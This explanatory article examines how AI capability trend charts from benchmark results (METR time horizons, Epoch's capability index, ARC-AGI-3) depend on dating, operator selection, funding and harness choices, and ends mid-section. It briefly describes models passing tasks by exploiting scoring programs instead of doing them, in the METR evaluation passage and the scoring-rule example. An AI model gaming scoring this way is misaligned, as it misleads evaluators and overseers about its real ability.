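# How reliable are AI capability trends built from benchmark results?

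## What is a benchmark-based capability trend series?

A benchmark-based capability trend series is a set of test results for artificial intelligence (AI) models, ordered by date and used as a measure of how fast AI is improving. Most familiar charts of AI progress are of this type. Each new model's published score adds a point to the chart, and a line through the points gives a rate, such as a doubling every seven months, which forecasters and journalists then quote.

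The data comes largely from leaderboards, which are public tables that rank models by score. Because a ranking doesn't need dates, anyone who turns one into a trend has to decide which date to give each score and how to handle months with no published results.

### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, and a model's score is the share it gets right. The developer is the company or group that trained the model being tested. The operator is the organisation that runs the benchmark and publishes its official results.

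A model needs other software to take a test. This software, called the harness (some authors write "scaffold"), gives the model the task, tools and memory, and runs the loop in which the model acts and sees what happened. Changing the harness can change the score. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a family of reasoning benchmarks, may report two results for one model on its newest test. One comes from a minimal harness that works the same way for every developer's model, and the other comes from a harness with memory features that the developer designed. ARC Prize labels the results separately because they measure different things.

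It also matters who did the testing. A verified result is one the operator produced itself or reproduced under its own rules. A self-reported result comes from whoever built the model or system, and nobody independent has reproduced it. Community submissions, which outside people and teams send to leaderboards, count as self-reported unless the operator has checked them.

The two kinds of result can differ widely. Anthropic reported that the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024 scored 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs some benchmarks and collects results from many others, ran the test on that model 16 times and got a mean of 55%, give or take 3 points. It attributed the difference to test settings but could not say which ones, since those who publish scores often leave out the prompt they used.

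The frontier is the best result that any model has achieved up to a given date. It is a running maximum, so it can rise or stay level but never fall, and a new model that scores below it leaves it unchanged.

### Three series that recur in the debate

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff estimate how long human experts need for each of a large set of software tasks, fit a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and find the point where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not the time the model spends on them, which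 is usually several times shorter. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines each AI model's results on many benchmarks into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical model behind the index, which puts model capability and benchmark difficulty on a single scale by using AI models that were tested on several of the same benchmarks. In a recent version, Epoch AI fitted the index to 59 benchmarks and reported scores for 264 models.

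ARC Prize's verified leaderboard lists results on the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which test whether a system can work out unfamiliar puzzles or, in the newest version, unfamiliar games. ARC Prize tests selected models itself, on tasks it does not publish. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost per task, so anyone who wants a trend has to add the dates.

The three series are not fully independent. The ECI includes METR's time horizons and the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks as inputs, so when the series rise together, some of their agreement comes from counting the same tests twice. The index also combines results from different sources. Epoch AI runs 13 of the 59 benchmarks itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on developers' own reports for the other 14, which are mostly older tests.

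### One score on its way to a chart

To evaluate a model such as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR usually gets access to the model and first tries it on a small practice set, where staff choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model six times on every task, about 1,000 runs in all. Afterwards they look for runs in which the model gained points by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, and human reviewers decide the doubtful cases. METR says the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

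METR posted the result for Opus 4.6 on 20 February. Databases can then add such a score. Epoch AI's database takes time horizons directly from METR's analysis, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. A new model can have a time horizon but be missing from the ECI, because Epoch AI leaves out of that index any model with fewer than four benchmark scores.

In the last step, an analyst reads the trend from the database. After 31 March, for example, an analyst who works by quarter looks up the highest value so far and records it for the first quarter of 2026. This step can discard a lot of information. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the horizon of Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A table with one number per quarter would include only the 12-hour estimate, without the interval.

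### Release, test, posting and reading

Each result in the series has four dates: when the developer released the model, when the operator tested it, when the operator posted the result, and when somebody read the series. A chart may use any of these dates, and the choice changes what the chart shows.

METR's chart plots time horizon against release date, as does the re-analysis *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). Release dates show when the public could first use a model of a given ability, but they are a poor guide to when that ability first existed, because developers hold models back. For example, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) describes three internal Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026 and were still unreleased in early November.

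The test date gets less attention, but it matters when an operator tests an early version of a model, because the version customers later receive may differ. ARC Prize treats results marked "preview" as unofficial, and its leaderboard notes include a plan to retest one such model after release.

The posting date is when outsiders could learn the result. The time between release and posting is the reporting lag, which varies widely. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), dates the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to 20 January 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 29 September 2025. METR's log lists the first on 6 March and the second on 30 September. A test that takes a week or more cannot fit between 29 and 30 September, so METR almost certainly had access to Sonnet 4.5 and tested it before its public release. If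 METR had posted the result one day later, a quarterly chart by posting date would have shown it in the fourth quarter instead of the third.

The reading date is the easiest to forget because a chart copied from a website seldom shows it, but it matters because operators revise old points. Economists call a data series as it stood on a given day a vintage, and the term fits here. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks and, as METR (2026) reported, re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had a horizon under the old set. Some of the others were no longer available to test. On 3 March it corrected a modelling mistake, which according to METR (2026) cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on early ones. Two people who looked up Opus 4.6 two weeks apart could therefore have found different horizon estimates from the same runs.

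The headline rate also varies between sources. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, reported that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributed a doubling every four months to "the original plot". The four-month figure comes from later estimates, which give more weight to recent models.

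### Quarters without a result

Benchmark results mostly form event-driven series, which gain a point only when a developer releases a model or an operator posts a result. In a calendar series, such as the unemployment rate, a statistical office publishes each figure on a fixed timetable, whether or not anything has changed.

Benchmark results can be grouped by calendar period. Stanford HAI takes the best model of each year and expresses its score as a percentage of a human baseline. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, this gives about 60% for 2024 and close to 100% for 2025. Because each point covers a whole year, a delay of a few weeks seldom matters much, but the series doesn't show when in 2025 the gain came.

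If the periods are shorter, some will contain no results. The analyst can leave those cells blank or carry the last value forward, but a carried-forward value looks the same as a quarter in which AI did not improve. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* charts the running maximum of METR's horizons by release date. The page lists its expected cadence as monthly and its latest observation as April 2026, so someone who visits in the autumn may not know why there are no newer values.

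The gap in METR's log is a real example of an empty stretch. METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026 and had added nothing more as of 2 September. Developers were still releasing models. METR named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon, and it warns readers not to treat its reporting as a complete record of the most capable models. The tasks had also become too easy to tell the best models apart, and METR called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America reports that METR had added tasks far longer than those in the original set. Someone who had carried the May value through July and August would have drawn a plateau that reflected METR's workload and the limits of its tasks.

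In an invented example, six models are tested on the same benchmark in one year, and the operator posts each score after some delay.

| Model | Released | Posted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 January | 2 February | 30% |
| B | 20 March | 15 April | 42% |
| C | 5 May | 28 May | 38% |
| D | 12 June | 9 October | 55% |
| E | 30 August | 20 November | 61% |
| F | 8 November | 10 December | 70% |

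An analyst who reads the series on 31 December can build the frontier in two ways.

| Quarter | Running maximum by release date | Running maximum by posting date |
|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 30% |
| Second | 55% | 42% |
| Third | 61% | blank, or 42% carried forward |
| Fourth | 70% | 70% |

By release date, the frontier rises every quarter, by 13, 6 and 9 points. By posting date, it rises by 12 points, stays flat in the third quarter, and then rises by 28, because three results were posted between October and December. Progress did not stall in the third quarter. Model E came out on 30 August with the best score of any model up to then, but its score had not been posted by the end of the quarter. The average pace is also faster by posting date, with a gain of 40 points between the first quarter and the fourth instead of 28, because the posting-date column starts lower and ends at the same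 score.

The drawback of using release dates is that the most recent quarters are always provisional. On 30 September, the release-date column would have shown 42% for both the first and second quarters and nothing for the third. The scores of D and E, posted in the autumn, then raised the second quarter to 55% and filled the third with 61%. A posting-date chart does not change in this way, apart from corrections, but it records when the public learned of progress, which may be months after a model came out.

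### What people do with the charts

Developers and start-ups use single scores for marketing. When ARC Prize launched its verification programme, it noted that organisations announce ARC-AGI scores at product launches and to raise money. ARC Prize also says that its data guide industry decisions about research, safety and policy, though this is its own account of its influence. Epoch AI similarly lists policymakers among the intended users of its database.

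Forecasters use the slope of a trend series to predict future capabilities. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made predictions for 2026. The longest time horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median guess to 24 hours in case the pace had picked up. Within two months, Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative, although she did not take the new figure literally.

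Other readers look for the trend getting steeper, since a faster rise could mean that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures around the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. It added that the acceleration may not extend to work whose correctness is hard to check.

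The estimate that caused the most alarm in 2026 came from METR on 5 November, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) called the assessment the most influential new evidence behind a wave of warnings about the near future, some of which predicted disaster within months. Readers cannot check much of the assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to a note at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

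Some observers think people already expect too much of such charts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares them with figures OpenAI and Google have released about their internal AI use. He argues that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. He does not blame METR for this. Benchmarks favour tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong, and he thinks much of the work inside a company is messier.

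## Who runs the benchmarks, and what do they choose to publish?

A benchmark series contains only the models an operator chose to test and the results it chose to post. A model may be missing from a chart because the test cost too much, the developer refused access, or the operator had no time, and the chart looks the same in each case.

### How ARC Prize selects models

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* requires a company that sells access to its models to have gross revenue of more than $10 million a month before those models qualify for the verified leaderboard. The idea is that a company with many paying customers needs a model that can handle many kinds of problems, so it has less reason to tune the model to one test. The rule also excludes most start-ups, even if one of them has the best model. Their results can go on a separate community leaderboard, which ARC Prize does not verify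 by default.

ARC Prize can run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, through another public provider if the developer offers no commercial access. The list also includes models from outside the United States. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* covers a Chinese model on all three versions of the benchmark.

Cost also affects which results get published. ARC Prize caps each run at $10,000, which matters most for models that reason at length, because longer reasoning costs more. But it doesn't apply the cap strictly. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports that the model's run with the Standard harness cost $26,000. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the cap which models are too expensive to appear. ARC Prize may also leave out some of a model's reasoning settings, for example when requests keep timing out, but it promises to disclose and explain any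 omission.

Each score comes from a single run, whereas Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. One run is cheaper but leaves more chance variation in the score, and a running maximum favors scores that are high by chance. Suppose five models are equally good and single-run scores vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the five scores will be about 3.5 points too high on average. With 16 runs per model, the excess would fall to about 0.9 points.

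The operator also decides how to run the model. In July 2026 OpenAI objected to its GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% score on ARC-AGI-3 and published a score of 38.3% from its own setup, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that harnesses built for the benchmark were not allowed. He accepted general settings that any customer could use, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". ARC Prize now labels its minimal harness Standard and the harness with the developer's features Provider Adapter. It doesn't promise both results for every model, so a series built from Provider Adapter scores may have fewer points.

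### When ARC Prize publishes, and who pays

If ARC Prize tests a model before its release, it must publish the result within 30 days of the release. If the model is already public, it must publish within 30 days of finishing the evaluation. The rule limits how long ARC Prize can hold a finished result, but it sets no deadline for starting a test. The newsletter writer Alberto pointed out in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that Anthropic's Fable was still waiting to be tested when GPT-5.6 Sol set a record on ARC-AGI-3, so the record was the best score only among the models ARC Prize had tested by then.

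If a developer gives ARC Prize early access to a model and then shelves it, the rule's 30-day period never begins, and the score may never appear. ARC Prize also reserves the right to unlist old models, so an analyst who wants a long series should save dated copies of the leaderboard.

Developers can also keep their models off the list. ARC Prize sends unpublished tasks to the developer's servers, so it requires the developer to agree not to keep any of the data. A developer that refuses cannot get a verified score.

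Some of the companies whose models ARC Prize tests also help fund it. It takes donations from individuals, foundations and AI companies, and also accepts computing credits. When it launched its verification programme, it announced five AI companies as sponsors of ARC-AGI-3. Its policy is to name donors publicly and give them no access to unpublished tasks and no say over what it tests or when it publishes. Board members and staff must disclose any shares, advisory roles, or past or pending jobs at a company whose models ARC Prize tests, and they take no part in decisions about that company.

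A panel of academics reviews these rules but does not check each result. The launch announcement named four members, and the policy now lists three. Outsiders can do some checking because ARC Prize publishes model outputs and costs for the two older benchmarks and game replays for ARC-AGI-3. They have no comparable record of the models ARC Prize declined to test.

### Epoch AI's mixed collection

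Epoch AI publishes its own and outside benchmark results in a database called the Benchmarking Hub. For its own tests, it gives priority to leading releases from the main AI companies. It also looks for the best open-weight models, models from outside the United States, and models whose training computation it can estimate. These choices suit research on how far open models trail closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights, but they don't produce a representative sample of all models.

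Epoch AI needs less cooperation from developers than an operator that tests unreleased models, because it runs models that are already available. It cannot test models that companies use only internally, citing PaLM and Gopher, two older Google and DeepMind models, as examples. It also leaves out base models, which have not had the further training that turns them into chat assistants.

When Epoch AI takes results from other organizations for its hub, it chooses benchmarks that reflect economically valuable work, follow a rigorous procedure, are widely used, and would cost too much for Epoch AI to run. It relies on the benchmarks' operators to check the scores. The hub therefore has the same gaps as its sources. For example, if METR skips a model, the hub has no time horizon for it either.

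Readers can check Epoch AI's own runs much more closely than the outside results. Since the overhaul described in Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025), they can look up the prompt, the model's answer and the score for each question, with some exceptions. Epoch AI has kept the logs for one mathematics test offline because of copyright concerns, and readers can see the model's work on only the ten public questions from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

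Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists about $50 million in larger donations with stated amounts, including about $47.8 million from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI also does paid work for companies whose models it tests. It has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, run a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic, and built FrontierMath for OpenAI. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares. When it chooses clients, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

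### OpenAI's role in FrontierMath

After a pilot funded by the investor Nat Friedman, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems from Epoch AI for the FrontierMath benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns all 300 and has the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50, for which it receives only the questions. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers. Other organizations therefore cannot repeat the test on the same problems unless OpenAI agrees.

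Epoch AI announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI, because its contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. Epoch AI had asked for permission before the announcement, but OpenAI gave it only ahead of announcing o3, the OpenAI model that then set a record on FrontierMath. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed to the benchmark, and The Decoder reported that Epoch AI had not systematically told them about OpenAI's involvement. The contract did not prevent Epoch AI from telling them that an AI company was funding the benchmark.

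In a reply to the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI called its inconsistent communication a mistake. It also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems. A commenter there urged Epoch AI to get the agreement in writing.

Outsiders had no good way to rule out that OpenAI had trained on the problems, though none of this shows that it did. Epoch AI was still finalising the holdout set when it published its clarification. Even a finished set of 50 problems can detect only a large advantage. If a model solves about half the problems, chance could easily produce a gap of 10 percentage points between its scores on the 50 holdout problems and on the other 250. Clear evidence that access to the solutions had helped would require a gap of roughly 15 points, assuming the two sets are equally hard.

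Epoch AI then promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. Its funding page lists later work for OpenAI, including a 2026 audit of the FrontierMath data. Other funders include Schmidt Sciences, which supported a pilot for a set of open mathematics problems. Disclosure helps readers judge the scores, but it doesn't give OpenAI's competitors the same access to the original problems.

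### METR's dependence on access

METR has weaker financial ties to AI companies. Its income comes mostly from donations, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. It has taken no funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. The companies do give it access to models and large amounts of free use, so its costs would rise if they stopped.

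METR prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of AI systems acting autonomously, according to its time-horizon page. It also tests some models to answer a research question or out of curiosity. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay critical of the chart, claims that METR adds only models it expects to push the frontier. METR's log includes exceptions. In June 2025, for example, METR added DeepSeek-V3, which was older and weaker than OpenAI's o3, a model on the chart since April. The claim may still describe METR's usual preference, since METR can't test every model and tries to cover notable releases.

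METR publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. A model that a company never releases therefore never enters the public series. To measure an open-weight model, METR needs a provider that runs the model correctly and does not keep any of METR's private tasks.

Outsiders cannot tell how many tests go unpublished. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that METR keeps secret which developer's unreleased model it is testing, and when. Only the researchers directly involved know, and they use code names. Developers would be unlikely to share unreleased models without this protection, but it hides a possible source of bias. If companies tended to cancel models that did badly in early tests, the published series would contain too many good results, and outsiders could not estimate the effect.

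Access to a company's internal systems brings further conditions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees can use Anthropic's offices and internal systems under an October 2026 arrangement. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions. Reuters had earlier reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish. These conditions concern risk reviews, and METR can test public models without them. They matter more when an analyst wants to add models the public cannot use to a series of benchmark results.

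### How much of the evidence comes from METR?

Public evidence on AI progress depends on a few operators. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) collected such evidence up to 12 August 2026 and found 71 substantive quantitative events, meaning benchmark results, field experiments and a few other measurements. Of these, 52 (73.2%) came from METR's current time-horizon programme.

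Costa summarises the concentration with the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. To calculate it, one takes each source's share of the total, squares it, and adds up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

METR's share is 52/71, or 0.732, and its square is 0.536. The squared shares of the other 15 sources add less than 0.006 in total, which brings the index to 0.542. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally large sources that would produce the same concentration, which here is 1.85. Costa's record draws on 16 sources, but it is slightly more concentrated than a record split evenly between two, which would have an index of 0.5.

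METR's 52 results cover only 26 models, because Costa records both a 50% and an 80% time horizon for each. METR reads both figures off the same fitted curve, so they come from the same runs. If each model counted once, the effective number of sources would rise to about 2.9, but METR would still account for most of the events (26 of 45, or 58%).

Costa points out that 52 measurements from one programme are not 52 independent replications. A replication tests a finding with new tasks or methods, so an error in the original is unlikely to recur. METR's results all use the same collection of tasks, estimates of human working time and curve-fitting method. If the human times for long tasks are too high, every model that reaches those tasks will look too capable, and testing another 20 models won't reveal the mistake.

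A shared error does not always distort the trend, however. If every time horizon were 30% too long, the doubling time would stay the same, because the line would move up without getting steeper. The slope changes when the error is larger for recent models than for early ones. METR corrected an error of this type in March 2026, reducing recent horizons more than early ones. A second operator with its own long tasks would be the best protection against such errors. Costa sees the lack of overlapping programmes as a weakness of the field, not a fault of METR's.

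His percentages call for some caution. The audit is a preprint by a single author, who selected its 62 AI systems partly to relate capability to the computation used in training. He calls it an audit sample, not a census, and lists four known systems that it leaves out. A count of every score in Epoch AI's hub would give METR a much smaller share.

The audit also shows how an operator's choice can exclude a whole class of models. None of the 35 open-weight systems in Costa's sample has a METR time horizon, yet METR's log includes DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and other open-weight models. The likely explanation is that METR added these before January 2026, when it changed its task set and re-estimated only some of the earlier models. Costa used only results from the new set. It may therefore be impossible to use the new data for a comparison of open and closed models that the old data allowed.

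### Publishing results in rounds

Computer hardware has an older tradition of publishing test results on a regular schedule. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) runs widely used tests of processor speed and groups the results by quarter. SPEC (2026) lists 64 results for the third quarter of 2026 on its newest processor benchmark. Hardware companies ran the tests on their own machines and submitted the scores. Every entry has a configuration file and the same columns, including the number of processor cores and the type of compiler (the software that turns source code into a runnable program).

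SPEC's fixed format makes differences in setup visible. Its list of all integer results has two entries for the Dell PowerEdge R770 server with the same two processors. One has a base score of 640 and the other 445, and only the lower one includes an energy measurement. Readers can see that the two tests differed and open the configuration files to find out how. SPEC also separates "base" scores, for which companies must follow stricter common rules, from "peak" scores, which allow more tuning. If a company skips the peak test, the table shows "Not Run" instead of a blank.

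MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for AI hardware and software, collects results in rounds. For each round, the organiser sets the test version and a deadline. Participants run the test under common rules and submit their scores with details of their setup. After a review, the organiser publishes the accepted results together.

Publishing results in rounds would solve several problems with AI leaderboards. All results in a round share a test version and a publication date. A missing result means that nobody submitted one in time, whereas on an event-driven leaderboard it may only mean that the operator was busy.

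Fixed closing dates and review periods delay the publication of scores. Suppose an AI benchmark had a closing date every three months, followed by a 30-day review. A model released at a random time would wait an average of about 46 days for the closing date, so its score would appear about 76 days after release. A model that just missed the closing date would wait four months for its score. Frontier models can lose their lead in less than four months.

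Rounds would not remove the selection problem either. Companies choose which machines to submit, and a few companies can dominate a list. Fujitsu, for example, accounts for 40 of SPEC's 64 results in the third quarter. An AI developer could likewise enter only its strongest models. Operators such as ARC Prize and METR avoid this by choosing public models themselves, and they could keep doing so while also marking gaps, as SPEC does. They could post scores as soon as they are ready and add a quarterly list of the notable models they did not test, with the reasons.

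## When can two benchmark results be compared?

The difference between two scores on a trend line reflects a difference between the models only if the tests were alike in every other way that affects a score. Both results need to come from the same benchmark version, with the same harness, resource budget and scoring rule. The analyst also needs to use the same rule to choose each model's configuration, such as how long it reasons before answering.

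### What a score depends on

Costa writes these conditions as an equation:

Y = h_bv(θ_mt; p, r, j) + ε

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y | the published score |
| θ_mt | the underlying ability of model m on date t, which nobody can observe directly |
| h_bv | the function that turns ability into a score on version v of benchmark b |
| p | the protocol, meaning the prompts and the harness |
| r | the resources the model may use during the test, such as tokens (the units of text it reads and writes), time or money |
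| j | the judge or scoring procedure |
| ε | random error |

The equation serves as a checklist, and Costa does not estimate it. If p, r, j and the benchmark version stay the same, a difference between two scores reflects a difference in ability, apart from random error. If any of them changes, the score can change even when the model is the same.

A model's measured ability is tied to the date of the test, because a company can change a model on its servers without changing the name. In *Harness or Model?*, a comparison of software for coding agents, Arjmandi (2026) therefore checked which model version the provider was serving before each scored phase of the experiment.

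Scoring rules can differ in ways that leaderboards seldom show. Arjmandi limited every run to 20 minutes and graded whatever code the model had written by then. Of the 81 runs that hit the limit, 22 had already produced a correct solution, but all 81 would have counted as failures under the original plan.

When METR's reviewers find a run in which a model exploited the scoring, someone also has to decide how to count it. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 50 legitimately, fails 30, and passes the other 20 by exploiting the scoring program. Its score is 50% if the operator counts those 20 runs as failures, 70% if it counts them as successes, and 62.5% if it leaves them out. This choice can affect a time horizon even more, because a few long tasks may determine where the fitted curve crosses 50%.

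The resource budget is the hardest condition to match. Developers let users choose a reasoning effort, such as "high" or "max", but "high" at one company may use a different amount of computation from "high" at another. An operator can give every model the same spending limit, or report each model's best score below some limit. Either rule can produce a usable series, as long as the operator doesn't switch between them.

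### ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses

In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both results on the same day. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

The harness matters because the benchmark requires a model to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it, so the model needs to remember what it has learned. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises the history when the conversation gets long, which developers call compaction.

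ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
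| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

The two headline scores were measured at different reasoning efforts, 62.7% at maximum and 99.9% at high. At equal effort, the choice of harness changes the score by between 36 and 81 points. Subtracting a fixed "harness bonus" from a score would not correct for this, because the table shows that reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness and hardly at all with the Provider Adapter.

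Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 held the previous record, with a score of 30.16% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The results page doesn't name the harness. The score almost certainly comes from the Standard harness or its direct predecessor, because ARC Prize didn't report the two conditions separately until Astra, and it told The Decoder in July that its official scores used a standardized approach without provider-specific settings.

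Astra scored 32.5 points higher than Opus 5 when both ran on the same harness, the software around the model. If an analyst uses Astra's Provider Adapter score instead, the gain grows to 69.7 points. The two models came out about 40 days apart, so the change of harness raises the apparent pace of improvement from about 24 points a month to about 52.

Even the 32.5-point gain comes from a comparison that is not fully matched. ARC Prize had little time to test Opus 5 and ran it on ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort. Astra scored 54.8% at high effort, a gain of 24.6 points, but the two companies' "high" settings may differ. The Decoder also reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had reached OpenAI's models through an older interface without features that Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, the two companies' models were tested under different conditions even though the harness had the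 same name. Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings.

The mismatched comparison is easy to make by accident. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of models by date, has a single column for ARC-AGI-3 with no harness labels. Opus 5 is listed at 30.16% and GPT-6 at 99.95%. Anyone who relies on that column would conclude that AI nearly solved the benchmark in September, although the best Astra run with the Standard harness scored less than two thirds of full marks. The column also lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.44%. That is almost 10 points above Astra's score with the Standard harness but 27 points below its score with the Provider Adapter, so readers can't tell from the list alone whether Sonnet 5.5 set a record.

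News coverage of Astra mistakenly compared its 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, on a different harness (Standard). With matched harnesses, the gain was 54.9 points instead of 92.1. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how the comparison spread, including through TNW's own launch report.

OpenAI had objected to this score in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one-sixth as much text.

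The official 7.8% comes from ARC Prize's unpublished games, so the effect of the two settings is the 25 points between 13.3% and 38.3%, which both come from the public games. OpenAI's 38.3% also doesn't show that Sol was better than Opus 5, which scored 30.2%, because the two scores come from different games and different harnesses. There is no simple way to convert scores between the two sets of games. According to ARC Prize's testing policy, the public games are harder and scores should be higher on the unpublished ones, but Sol scored lower on the unpublished games.

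The Standard harness is more practical for a trend because older models already have results on it. The Provider Adapter is a good choice for measuring what customers can achieve, but the older models would need to be tested again with it. The choice of harness could change the measured gain a great deal. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level. If that result held up on the same games, the gain from Opus 5 to Astra would be 32.5 points with a minimal harness and close to zero with elaborate ones. Chollet's objection to harnesses made for the benchmark would apply to Nvidia's harness, since such software can contain part of the solution.

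### Prompts, interfaces and hosting companies

Few benchmarks depend on memory as heavily as ARC-AGI-3. In a newsletter post on how evaluators run benchmarks, Epoch AI examined other choices that can change a score and found that the size of their effects varies a lot.

Prompt wording matters little for recent models on simple tests. Four popular software packages each use a different prompt for the GPQA Diamond questions, and their default randomness settings also differ. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and randomness settings on gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so scores in this range have a standard error of about 3 points, and Epoch AI found the differences statistically insignificant.

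Harnesses made a larger difference on SWE-bench Verified, where changing the harness moved the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model. Epoch AI considers the harness the most important choice in setting up a test of this kind.

The connection to the model can also introduce errors. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench between testing through its own interface and through a common standard one. In tau-bench, an AI agent deals with a simulated user. For open-weight models, the tester must also pick a company to host the model. Epoch AI ran several such models on GPQA Diamond, four times with each host, and found that some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers or refused requests when they were busy. One host ignored the setting for reasoning effort, so the low, medium and high versions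 of gpt-oss performed the same.

Epoch AI deliberately counted those errors as wrong answers to see how much they affect scores. For its public database, it normally reruns a test until the errors are gone, so published scores should be less affected. But the errors were more common with a recent model, GLM-4.6, than with the established Qwen3. Operators want to test new models quickly, when hosting is least reliable, so the newest open-weight model on a trend chart is more likely than the older ones to have a score that is too low.

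### Why coding harnesses differ so little on average

Two experiments from 2026 seem to contradict the view that harnesses matter so much. Each kept the model fixed and changed only the harness.

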